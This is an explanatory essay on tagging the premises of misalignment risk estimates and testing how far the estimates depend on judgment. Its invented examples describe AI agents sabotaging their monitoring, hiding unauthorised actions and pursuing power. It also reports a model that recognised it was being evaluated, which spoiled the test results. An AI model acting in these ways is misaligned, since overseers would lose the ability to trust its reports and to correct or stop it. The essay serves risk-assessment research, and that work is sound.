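# Marking what each premise of a misalignment risk estimate rests on, and testing how much depends on judgment

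## What the practice is and what it is meant to reveal

A misalignment risk estimate is the probability that AI systems acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them will cause a specified harm, anything from sabotage inside one company to human extinction. Analysts usually calculate it by breaking the route to harm into separate claims, giving each a probability, and multiplying the probabilities. Some of these probabilities are based on data and others on opinion, but the final figure doesn't show how much it depends on each.

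One proposed remedy is to label every claim with what its probability rests on, then recalculate the estimate while changing only the probabilities that rest on opinion. If the final figure hardly changes, opinion matters less than a reader might have feared. If it varies widely, say from one in a thousand to one in ten, the reader learns which opinion is responsible and therefore where new evidence would help most.

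### Two estimates of 2%

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 drivers, 200 of whom had an accident last year. It puts the chance that any given driver will have an accident next year at 2%. Suppose also that a safety analyst at an AI company estimates a 2% chance that, in the company's next large deployment of an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision), the agent will sabotage the company's systems and cause serious damage. Nothing of the kind has happened there before, and she reached her estimate by thinking hard and writing down numbers that seemed right.

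Both entries would appear as "2%" in a list of risks, so a reader couldn't tell that new information could change one far more than the other. Another year of claims might shift the insurer's figure to 1.9% or 2.1%, while a well-informed colleague could persuade the analyst in an afternoon to multiply hers by five or divide it by ten.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* draws a similar contrast. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past accidents, but AI-caused extinction has no reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases from which to take a frequency. The essay objects to using such probabilities in policy, not to academic forecasting. Its objection is strongest when an estimate is published as a number alone. If it comes with an account of what each part rests on, policymakers can at least discount the parts that are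 opinion.

### How a chain of premises produces the figure

The analyst reached her 2% through three claims about the deployment:

- Access: the agent receives permission to change the code that monitors it. Probability 0.5.
- Sabotage: given that permission, the agent weakens the monitoring in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it. Probability 0.4.
- Damage: given such sabotage, staff fail to notice in time and serious damage follows. Probability 0.1.

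Each claim is a premise. The numbers for sabotage and damage are conditional probabilities: each is the probability of one event on the assumption that certain other events have happened. With a vertical bar standing for "given", the rule for combining them is

P(access and sabotage and damage) = P(access) × P(sabotage | access) × P(damage | access and sabotage)

which here comes to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%. A series of premises multiplied in this way is a premise chain, and the product is the final estimate. The rule does not require the events to be independent of one another, but it does require every probability to take the earlier premises as given. If the analyst had asked herself how often staff miss sabotage in general, and not how often they would miss it from an agent that had already tampered with the monitoring, she would have answered the wrong question and probably come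 out too low.

Chains of this kind are common in writing on AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites one with three links: the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if someone misuses it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI has six links.

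### Misalignment, loss of control and evaluations

The analyst's sabotage premise is about misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, defines misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Misalignment varies in degree, and mild cases are familiar, such as the report's example of an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user.

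Loss of control is a possible consequence. In the same report, the term covers scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a broader definition from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires only that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Two analysts who both write "5% chance of loss of control" may therefore disagree considerably if one is using the European definition and the other means something irreversible.

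Most of the data on an AI system's capabilities and propensities come from evaluations, which are tests under conditions the tester sets. A capability evaluation shows what a system can do, and a propensity evaluation shows how often it does so when it has the choice. For example, an agent might be able to copy itself to another server when a tester tells it to (capability) but almost never do so unprompted, even when the tester has it read that it will be replaced (propensity). A risk model needs both kinds of evidence. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from an international group of AI safety researchers, describes the science of evaluating capabilities and propensities as not fully mature, and adds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

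### Likelihood and strength of support

The probability of an outcome is different from how well the evidence supports that probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates the difference with a die. Someone has seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. They might reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three faces they have seen has a star. But only one face in six is known to have a star, which gives 1/6, a quantity Lohn calls Belief. Two faces are known to be blank, so at most four could have stars, which gives 4/6, or Plausibility. The difference between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three unseen faces.

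Lohn applies the same method to experts. Each expert's view is represented by three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance. The probability is C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance. An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance therefore gives a probability of 0.25, and so does an expert who knows almost nothing, with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and ignorance of 0.996.

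This could matter for real disagreements. In one forecasting study that Lohn discusses, a "concerned" group put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.25 and a group of "skeptics" put it at 0.001, a 250-fold gap. Arithmetically, both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only over the case against it and how much they do not know. That is doubtful, and Lohn thinks the groups' arguments point to different levels of Belief. But the study found one difference that bears directly on premise chains. The concerned group was more willing to give weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics tended to distrust them.

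Lohn's remedy is to ask experts two further questions, one about the strength of the evidence for the outcome and one about the evidence against it. He concedes that the answers would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable. Tagging premises draws the same distinction more crudely. People record only what sort of evidence lies behind each probability, which a second reader can check, and they don't have to put a number on their own ignorance. The drawback is that two premises with the same tag may have very unequal support.

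### The three tags

Go back to the analyst, whose three probabilities were all opinion, and suppose that she now looks for evidence.

For the premise about access, she finds company records showing that 50 of the last 100 large deployments gave the agent permission to change its monitoring code. She can now mark the premise as measured, because the records count what it describes in the setting it describes.

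For sabotage, she has no record from real deployments, but a testing team ran the agent through 100 simulated ones, and it weakened the monitoring in 40. She keeps 0.4 as the probability. The premise is now extrapolated, because she has applied an evaluation result to another setting. This requires a transfer assumption, which here is that the agent will weaken monitoring as often in real use as it did in the test. Lohn gives an example of how much can depend on such an assumption. In one study, AI models advocated tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations, but that figure doesn't show how real crises will develop or how far leaders would defer to a machine's advice.

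She finds no evidence about damage. No agent at the company has sabotaged anything, so no one knows how quickly staff would notice. Her 0.1 still rests on argument, so the premise counts as judged.

The final estimate is still 2%, but what it rests on has changed, and only the tags show the change. Three tags are coarser than pedigree scoring, an older method that grades the evidence behind each input on several scales, but they are enough to show which inputs have no data to constrain them.

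### From tags to a test, in five steps

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how far the output moves. In a chain of multiplied probabilities, doubling any one input doubles the result, so a premise's influence on the estimate depends on how far its value could plausibly move, regardless of its place in the chain. The analyst might accept anything from 0.01 to 0.5 for damage. With the other two premises fixed at 0.5 and 0.4, the final estimate then runs from 0.2% to 10%. That fifty-fold spread comes entirely from one judgment about how alert the staff are, and a few exercises with staged sabotage might narrow it a good deal.

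The full practice has five steps.

1. Write the risk model as a chain of premises, each specific enough for evidence to bear on it.
2. Tag each premise as measured, extrapolated or judged.
3. Give each premise a central value, which is the best single probability, and a range, which is an interval meant to contain the true value with 90% confidence.
4. Recompute the final estimate while only the judged premises move through their ranges. This is judgment-only variation.
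5. Use the result to choose what evidence to gather next, and report the tags and the spread together with the final estimate.

Step 4 holds the measured and extrapolated premises fixed to show how much the estimate depends on judgment, but those premises are still uncertain. The analyst's 0.4 for sabotage could be badly wrong if the simulation was unrealistic, and a narrow range from varying only the judgments would not rule that out.

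### Why misalignment estimates need it more than most

An insurer can eventually compare a forecast with what happened, but nobody can do that for a loss of control that has not occurred. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that loss of control is fully observable only after the fact, when it may be too late to prevent. *Singapore Consensus 2026* notes that the field is becoming more concrete but still calls the assessment of this risk "more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". At least one AI developer has left misalignment out of its ordinary risk modelling, citing the "exploratory nature" of the risk, a reason that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down as thin.

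Data exist for the earlier links in the chain, and they are improving. Huang and colleagues scored 13 models on 29 tasks covering misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the evasion of monitoring, and multiplied the three results to get a single score. They then put the models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure whenever a model completed a harmful objective without the monitor catching it. The score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate across models, and a weaker correlation of 0.57 for individual pairs of model and scenario. This is useful evidence that tests that take little effort to run can predict the results of tests that take much more. But the score is an index, not a probability, and the failures it predicts happened in simulation. An analyst who used those failure rates to support a premise about real deployments would have to tag that premise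 as extrapolated.

Test results are also an unusually unreliable guide to behaviour in real use here, because some models can recognise a test. *Singapore Consensus 2026* reports that Claude 4.6 so frequently mentioned being under evaluation that the evaluator, Apollo Research, concluded its results could not offer reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment. The problem extends beyond alignment tests. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the expert review on an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk.

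That leaves much to judgment, and experts disagree. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention, given how severe it could be. The report traces the dispute to different expectations about future capabilities, how systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them, which are the same subjects the premises cover. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), a write-up of an interactive risk model, says that one expert in this field may give 15% where another gives 80%, a spread that would be uncommon between two meteorologists forecasting rain.

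### A proposal built from older tools

None of the parts is new. According to Murray and colleagues, expert elicitation, ranges instead of single values, and repeated random sampling to carry uncertainty through a model are established practice in fields such as nuclear power and finance. They combine these in a six-step method for AI, which they intend to cover loss of control, though they have tested it most extensively on cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), also from SaferAI, the organisation behind that work, models AI-assisted cybercrime and analyses how much each risk factor contributes to the uncertainty in the result. That analysis is close to the fourth step of the practice described here, but applied to cybercrime instead of misalignment.

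*A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* is the closest precedent for misalignment. It replaces the single probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises with a distribution. One setting bases the width of each distribution on how much Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about that premise, and another applies the same amount of uncertainty to all six. Neither setting bases the width on whether a premise rests on data or on argument, and the model has no setting that varies only the premises resting on argument.

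Searches up to December 2026 found no published misalignment estimate that carries out all five steps, so the practice is a proposal with no track record. It could be tried on Carlsmith's argument and on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers posed by the company's own Claude models, but neither came with tags of this kind.

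## Writing the risk model so that each premise can be tagged

A premise can be tagged only if it is clear what evidence would count for or against it. Nobody could measure "AI agents might get out of hand", or extrapolate to it from a test, because two readers would picture different agents doing different things. The first step is therefore mostly careful wording, starting with the outcome at the end of the chain.

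### Outcome, period and systems

Draft guidance on uncertainty from EFSA, the European Union's food safety agency, treats a question as well defined if someone with enough information could answer it precisely. Many questions about AI catastrophe fail that test because they combine several outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three. Extinction means that no humans are left. In irreversible civilizational collapse, people may survive but are unable to restore a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses its influence over its own long-term course, possibly while remaining prosperous. Because human populations are scattered, an argument for extinction has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere, whereas disempowerment needn't begin with a disaster.

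Loss of control needs the same care. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* distinguishes an active form, in which an AI system undermines human control, from a passive form, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. A chain of premises about an agent that hides what it does covers only the active form.

The period and the systems covered can change a probability enormously. Suppose that one agent has a 0.23% chance of doing something seriously unauthorised in a year. If a company runs 1,000 such agents and they behave independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

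1 − (1 − 0.0023)^1000 ≈ 0.9

so "an agent takes an unauthorised action" could reasonably get 0.0023 or 0.9, depending on whether the premise is about one agent or all of them. Independence is a further assumption. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, points out that a common model or a shared environment can make agents fail together. The answer could then lie anywhere between the probability for one agent and that probability multiplied by the number of agents (or 1, if the product is larger). Here that means anywhere from 0.23% to certainty.

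### Wording each premise, and the running example

Bouke's definition of an out-of-scope attempt is a good model for wording premises. The operator or the environment sets out what an agent may touch, and any action aimed at something else counts as an attempt, whatever the agent intended. Someone with the logs and the list of permissions could therefore determine whether an attempt occurred without inferring intent. If intent matters to the risk, it can be a separate premise.

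A premise can be stated in words as long as it is definite. EFSA's *Uncertainty Analysis Guidance* treats any well-defined qualitative conclusion as the answer to a yes/no question, so it can be given a probability. Each premise also needs its assumptions stated. Bouke splits the chance that an agent oversteps successfully into the chance that it tries and the chance that an attempt succeeds, and notes that the product is exact only because both refer to the same executions with the same history. Multiplying one company's rate of attempts by another company's rate of success would give a number with no clear meaning.

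The running example is an invented chain about one AI developer and the agents it runs over one year.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: the agents take at least one consequential unauthorised action | 0.9 | 90% | Logs of their actions, set against their permissions |
| P2: given P1, they also hide such an action | 0.3 | 27% | Their own reports, set against the logs |
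| P3: given P1 and P2, some of this serves a lasting aim of gaining power | 0.2 | 5.4% | The same pattern in unrelated tasks, and study of the model's internal workings |
| P4: given P1 to P3, the developer fails to detect and stop it in time | 0.3 | 1.62% | A reconstruction of what the agents did and when staff responded |
| P5: given P1 to P4, it leads to irreversible loss of control | 0.1 | 0.162% | Whether anyone can still redirect the agents or shut them down |

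The final estimate is 0.16%, or about 1 in 620. Bouke found 22 publicly documented incidents, dated from January 2025 to September 2026, in which agents had gone or tried to go beyond what their operators allowed, which supports the seemingly high value for P1. The developer still has to set a threshold for "consequential", such as an effect on another company's systems, and decide which year to use when an action in December leads to a loss of control in March. The simplest rule is to use the year of the action.

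Some premises are harder to settle than others. Nobody can yet tell with confidence whether a model has a lasting aim, so P3 passes EFSA's test only in principle. P2 has a subtler problem because the best-hidden actions never reach the records. Bouke makes the same point about monitoring in general, noting that when agents conceal their actions, logs miss some of them and the estimated rates are too low.

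### Splitting a premise that mixes data and opinion

The safety analyst with the 2% estimate gave a probability of 0.1 to the premise that, given sabotage, staff fail to notice in time and serious damage follows. This premise contains two claims, and she could gather evidence on the first much more easily than on the second. Suppose she stages 100 acts of sabotage and staff miss 20. She can now write the two claims separately.

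- Test result: staff missed 20 of the 100 staged acts.
- Transfer assumption: staff miss real sabotage by an agent as often as they miss staged sabotage, so 0.2 carries over unchanged.
- Judged remainder: given that staff miss it, serious damage follows. Probability 0.5.

The product is still 0.1, but a colleague who thinks a real agent would be subtler than the testers can now change the specific figure he disagrees with. If he thinks staff would miss real sabotage twice as often, the 0.2 becomes 0.4 and the product becomes 0.2, and nobody has to revisit the damage estimate. The chain gains only one premise, because the assumption that the test figure applies to a real agent stays attached to that figure and isn't listed separately. "Staff miss it" is tagged as extrapolated and "damage follows" as judged.

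Before a test result can be applied to another setting, it sometimes has to be split into how often the agent tries to overstep and how often the environment lets it. For example, an agent might overstep in 5% of its attempts at a task because it tries to in 10% and the test environment lets half of those tries through. A company whose permissions block nine tries in ten would expect a rate of 1%, provided its agents try as often. An analyst who knew only the 5% figure couldn't make that correction. Bouke, who proposes this split, warns that the two parts aren't fully separate, because how often an agent tries depends partly on the opportunities the environment offers. The risk also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt carries a 1% risk and nothing else ends the run, the risk is about 10% over ten attempts and 63% over a hundred. Published tests seldom allow such corrections.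 None of the 102 evaluations that Bouke audited reported everything needed to estimate the whole process.

Murray and colleagues use expert judgment to convert benchmark scores into probabilities. For each step in a model of a cyberattack, they choose the benchmark with the most relevant tasks, then ask experts how probable the step would be if a given task were the hardest an AI model could reliably do. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve from test score to probability. They accept that the benchmark will often match the step imperfectly. The practice described here would list the score and the curve separately, since the score is a test result and the curve is an opinion about what that result means.

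Splitting steps also has drawbacks, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. An expert asked whether a state-backed group will break into a network can draw on everything she knows about such groups. If the model lists particular ways of breaking in, it will miss some that her overall answer would have allowed for. Experts estimating narrow steps may also each have a different mechanism in mind, in which case their combined figures don't describe a coherent scenario. The team generally keeps splitting until an expert could estimate each step, but leaves out steps that the outcome doesn't require and steps that could fail only in a way an earlier step already covers. It also leaves a step whole when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

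Tagging also suggests that a premise is worth splitting when its parts would get different tags, or when one of them could feasibly be tested. If both parts would still rest on judgment and neither could be tested, splitting the premise only adds another number to argue about.

### Too many premises

Long chains can also push the estimate down for no good reason. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican presidential nominee. He listed six stages and thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies out to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Arbital's wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. The article accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable at the start, but it faults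 the assumption that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have a 50% chance at each remaining one.

The multiple-stage fallacy is the mistake of making an outcome look improbable by listing many stages and multiplying their probabilities. The result comes out too low because people are reluctant to assign any stage a probability as high as 0.95 or 0.99. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2^n, whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% fell between the two, and Soares suspected that it reflected the format more than the evidence.

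Merging premises is a simple way to check for this. In the running example, P4 and P5 together imply that hidden power-seeking by agents has a 3% chance of ending in irreversible loss of control. The developer could ask someone who hasn't seen the split to estimate that probability directly. If the answer is 10%, the developer can't tell from the arithmetic which figure is right, but the estimate clearly depends on how many premises the question is split into.

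Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the fallacy, calls this style of reasoning "a doomed methodology" and wants people to give it up altogether. One of his examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had made each step conditional on the ones before it, and that businesses multiply stages all the time. They predict what share of people will get from first contact to a purchase by estimating the rate at each step, which Kaufman says works much better than guessing the overall rate. His defence is fair, but a business can usually count how many people pass each step, so most of its premises are measured. The example doesn't show that multiplying works when most of the premises are judged.

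A forecaster commenting on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) said that good forecasters often break questions into steps like this, though he recalled using no more than about four himself. He thought that people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen, and that going through the steps corrects for this. Carlsmith replied to Soares that arguments differ in how many separate conditions they really contain. Winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack is a chain of unlikely events however anyone words it. A risk model should therefore have only as many steps as its subject requires.

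### Premises that depend on one another

Arbital suggests that Silver also erred by estimating the later stages from what he believed in August, without imagining how his beliefs would have changed by the time Trump had won four stages. People can make this error even if they know the rule about conditional probabilities, because they revise their views less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one. In the running example, the risk of this error is greatest at P4, where a developer might take 0.3 straight from its record of catching ordinary mistakes.

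An unstated assumption shared by two premises causes a similar problem. Suppose that P4 and P5 both depend on whether agents can alter the developer's logs, and that there is a 20% chance they can. The developer then has these figures.

| | Agents can alter the logs (20%) | Agents cannot (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer fails to stop them in time | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Irreversible loss of control follows | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

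Multiplying the averages gives 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Working through each case separately gives

0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.06

which is twice as much, and would raise the final estimate from 0.16% to 0.32%. The reason is that a failure to stop the agents is itself a sign that they can alter the logs. Once it has happened, the chance that they can is 60%, not 20%, so the right value for P5 would be 0.2. The running example keeps 0.1 on the understanding that the developer has already made this adjustment.

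Carlsmith's remedy, in his replies to Soares, is to make the common factor an explicit premise. If Trump's chances depend mainly on whether he is an unusually effective campaigner, the forecaster should estimate the probability that he is one, then add the cases where he wins without being one. For AI risk, Carlsmith named a rapid, concentrated jump in capabilities and general incompetence in society's response as factors that might link several premises. He was less persuaded that all the premises are correlated, since the difficulty of alignment has no obvious connection with when advanced AI arrives.

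An analyst can look for shared assumptions by writing a one-line reason for each premise's number. If "our logs are reliable" appears under both P4 and P5, the two numbers depend on the same judgment, and anyone who varies one should vary the other too.

### Routes that the chain leaves out

Even a flawless chain gives only the probability of reaching the outcome by one pathway. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that blocking a step lowers the risk from that pathway, but that supporting a claim about overall risk also requires examining alternative pathways and the weaknesses they share. The running example describes agents that hide their actions and seek power. It doesn't cover the gradual loss of control that Chin (2025) describes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. That pathway is unintentional and involves many AI systems, which displace human workers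 until people lose their autonomy, without any single agent causing a decisive event.

A version for the developer might run as follows. Staff hand over the running of critical systems to agents (0.2). Given that, they lose the ability to take the work back (0.25). Given both, the agents' behaviour drifts away from what anyone intended and nobody can ever correct it (0.02). No agent hides anything or wants power, and the product is 0.1%. For two routes the rule is

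P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

where the last term stops the cases in which both happen from counting twice. If the routes are independent, that term is negligible and the total is 0.162% + 0.1% = 0.262%, an increase of more than 60%. If the second route occurred only in years when the first did too, it would add nothing and the total would stay at 0.162%. The true figure lies between these two unless the routes tend to exclude each other, and even then it cannot exceed the plain sum.

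Some routes are hard to model this way. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market, and the three numbers above are cruder than any in the main chain. But leaving the route out would amount to giving it a probability of zero.

An analyst can look for missing routes by supposing that one premise is false and asking how worried she would still be. Soares thought Carlsmith's chain missed accidental deployment of a dangerous system and other surprises that break one of its conditions. Carlsmith added the possibility that alignment proves easy and people fail at it anyway. He doubted that such cases made up more than about half of the risk. But if they made up half, including them would double the estimate, so even on his view the omission could matter as much as a large change to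 one premise.

### Chains that end in safety

The broader dispute is about whether catastrophe or survival should need the long list of conditions. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes Carlsmith's model as an intersection of six conditions, all of which must hold for catastrophe, and Soares's as a union of conditions, any one of which could be enough. Soares argues that whichever outcome gets the long list will tend to look unlikely. He illustrates this with a list for survival, using numbers he did not endorse. Humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and competently (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

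Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about the number of people involved. A chain of premises that ends in catastrophe can lead readers to ask whether a particular AI system will disempower humanity. Lifland thinks they should also ask how likely the world is to reach a stable position, where it is nearly certain that nobody will deploy such a system. If that position is hard to reach, some premises about catastrophe should get very high probabilities, which people hesitate to give because they sound overconfident.

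Carlsmith agreed that such a position matters, but he thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other things, including the misuse of well-behaved AI and disasters unrelated to AI. He replied to Soares that survival might not need all three conditions. Some people might survive with less than 20 years, for example, so the reversed chain had also left out routes to its outcome. If meeting all three conditions guarantees survival, and half of the cases that lack at least one of them also turn out well, the chance of survival rises from 22.5% to about 61%.

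So neither direction is neutral, but an analyst can write chains in both. Each chain gives a minimum probability for its outcome, provided that its conditions are enough to bring the outcome about. For the developer in the running example, a safe year would follow if monitoring flagged every action that threatened control (0.9), staff stopped each of them in time (0.95) and staff stayed able to run the company's systems without the agents (0.95). The product is 81%. The two routes to loss of control account for another 0.26%. That leaves about 18.5% of the probability in cases that none of the chains describes, such as a year in which monitoring misses something but no harm results. Most of those cases presumably end well. But if only one in a hundred of them ended in irreversible loss of control, they would add about 0.19%, more than the entire original estimate.

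## Deciding whether a premise is measured, extrapolated or judged

A tag records where a premise's number came from, not how likely or important the premise is. An analyst chooses the tag by asking two questions in order and stopping at the first yes.

1. Does the number come from a count of the thing the premise describes, in the setting the premise names? If so, the premise is measured.
2. Does the number come from an evaluation of the same behaviour, together with a stated transfer assumption? If so, the premise is extrapolated.

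If the answer to both is no, the premise is judged.

A premise can cite data and still be judged. The safety analyst gave sabotage a probability of 0.4, citing a test in which her agent weakened the monitoring in 40 of 100 simulated deployments. A colleague can check whether the test determines her number by asking what she would have written if the agent had done so in only 10. If she would have written 0.1, it does. If she would have kept 0.4 because it had always seemed about right to her, the premise is judged.

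A measured premise still uses the past to predict the future, just as the insurer estimates next year's risk from last year's accidents. This is reasonable as long as the agents, their permissions and the company's record-keeping stay much the same. If the company brings in a new model, its old logs come from a different model, and the premise becomes extrapolated until the new model has its own record.

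A premise counts as extrapolated only if testers have observed the behaviour it is about. With a transfer assumption, an analyst can use the rate at which agents hide mistakes in a simulation to estimate the rate in real work, but she can't turn a score on a coding benchmark into the probability that a cyberattack succeeds. When experts draw a curve from scores to probabilities, as they do for Murray and colleagues, the curve is opinion, so a premise that depends on it is judged. The transfer assumption also has to be narrow enough to constrain the estimate. If the analyst would accept that real agents sabotage monitoring anywhere from never to always, the simulation doesn't limit her number, and that premise is judged too.

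### The weakest step decides

When a premise's number depends on several steps, as many do, the premise takes the weakest tag among them. Measured is the strongest tag, followed by extrapolated and then judged. The analyst's premise about damage, before she split it, is therefore tagged as judged, even though part of its 0.1 came from staged exercises.

The transfer assumption doesn't count as a step here. It always involves some judgment, so counting it would make every extrapolated premise a judged one.

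Medicine has a similar convention. Panels that rate the evidence for a treatment usually give the whole body of evidence the lowest rating among the outcomes that are critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*

Checking only an analyst's own arithmetic can miss a weak assumption, because the assumption may lie in numbers taken from other sources. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes a calculation by the Dutch public health institute, which found that overhead power lines add 0.4 to 0.5 cases of childhood leukaemia a year to a national total of about 110. A later review listed 35 assumptions behind that figure. The most influential assumptions also had the weakest support, and the most troublesome were hidden in numbers that the institute had taken from other disciplines. One of these was that power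 lines cause leukaemia at all, which the ministry had asked the institute to assume.

Each tag comes with a short note giving the number's source, its date and what would change it. Without the note, a second person can't check the tag, and nobody can tell when it is out of date.

### The running example with its tags

The developer in the running example could record its five premises like this.

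| Premise | Tag | Source and date | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: consequential unauthorised action (0.9) | Measured | Logs from January 2025 to September 2026, with four such actions | A new model, wider permissions, or signs that the logs are incomplete |
| P2: the agents hide one (0.3) | Extrapolated | 100 simulated years, August 2026; the agents hid at least one action in 30 | A comparison of real reports with the logs |
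| P3: a lasting aim of gaining power (0.2) | Judged | Discussion among three researchers, September 2026 | A reliable way to identify such aims |
| P4: the developer fails to stop it in time (0.3) | Extrapolated | 40 exercises, June 2026; staff failed in 12 | Exercises with subtler agents, or a real case |
| P5: irreversible loss of control (0.1) | Judged | A written argument, September 2026 | Drills in shutting down agents that resist |

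P1 needs a little arithmetic because the logs cover 21 months and the premise covers a year. Four actions in 21 months is about 2.3 a year. If they happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − e^(−2.3) ≈ 0.9

The developer has run the same model with the same permissions throughout, so the count describes the setting in the premise.

For P2, the developer assumes that agents hide real actions as often as simulated ones. That could easily be wrong if the agents recognise a simulation and behave better in it. In the exercises for P4, staff tried to stop an agent that testers had told to gain power covertly. The weakness there is the transfer assumption that an agent with such an aim of its own would be no harder to stop than one following instructions.

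P3 is the premise most likely to be tagged wrongly, because the developer has a relevant test. In invented dilemmas, its agents chose the option that gave them more power 15% of the time. But the test measured choices in dilemmas, not lasting aims behind hidden actions, and the researchers reached 0.2 by discussing what the 15% might mean, so P3 is judged. P5 is also judged, because there is no test for it.

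Three of the five premises have data behind them, and their probabilities multiply to 8.1%. The other two rest on judgment, and they lower the final estimate to 0.16%. A reader who accepted all the data but rejected both judgments would have no reason to think the risk was below 8%.

### NUSAP and the pedigree of a number

The idea of labelling a number with its origins goes back to NUSAP, a notation that Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz set out in a 1990 book on the quality of science used in policy. NUSAP stands for five things to record about a number, and P2 can illustrate all of them.

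- Numeral: 0.3.
- Unit: probability, for a year in which the agents have taken a consequential unauthorised action.
- Spread: how inexact the number is, here partly because there were only 100 simulated years.
- Assessment: an overall opinion of its reliability, such as "probably optimistic, since agents may recognise the test".
- Pedigree: an account of how people produced the number, scored on several criteria.

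Spread and reliability are separate. Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992), in *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research*, illustrate the difference with a gun whose sight is faulty, so that the shots may land close together but far from the bullseye. If ten experts all gave P5 a probability near 0.1, the spread would be small, but they could all be wrong. P1 is the reverse case, because four events are too few for a precise rate but are the right events to count.

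Experts score pedigree with a matrix that describes each level from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong). The guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, includes a matrix with four criteria for emissions data, and its wording is general enough to try on P2.

| Criterion | A score of 4 | A score of 0 | P2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy: how close is the thing measured to the thing wanted? | An exact measure | No clear relation | 2 | Hiding in a simulation should go with hiding in real work, but isn't the same |
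| Empirical basis | Controlled experiments and large samples | Crude speculation | 3 | Direct observation, but a small sample |
| Rigour of the method | Best practice in an established discipline | No discernible rigour | 2 | An acceptable method whose reliability experts dispute |
| Validation | Checked against independent measurements of the same thing | No check | 0 | Nobody has compared the result with real behaviour |

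The scores add up to 7 out of a possible 16, a strength of 0.44. Scoring P4 the same way gives 6, or 0.38, because an agent following testers' orders is a weaker proxy and gets 1 on that criterion. P2 and P4 have the same tag, so only the scores show this difference. The zero for validation is more useful still, because it shows the developer what is missing.

Pedigree scoring has worked on more than simple measurements. Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues tried NUSAP in four case studies and found that it could assess a model's assumptions as well as its parameters (*Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment*, 2005). The drug company Novartis has adapted pedigree scoring to models of diseases and doses in its *Uncertainty Assessment Pedigree Table* (2020), which has nine criteria, including a model's ability to extrapolate.

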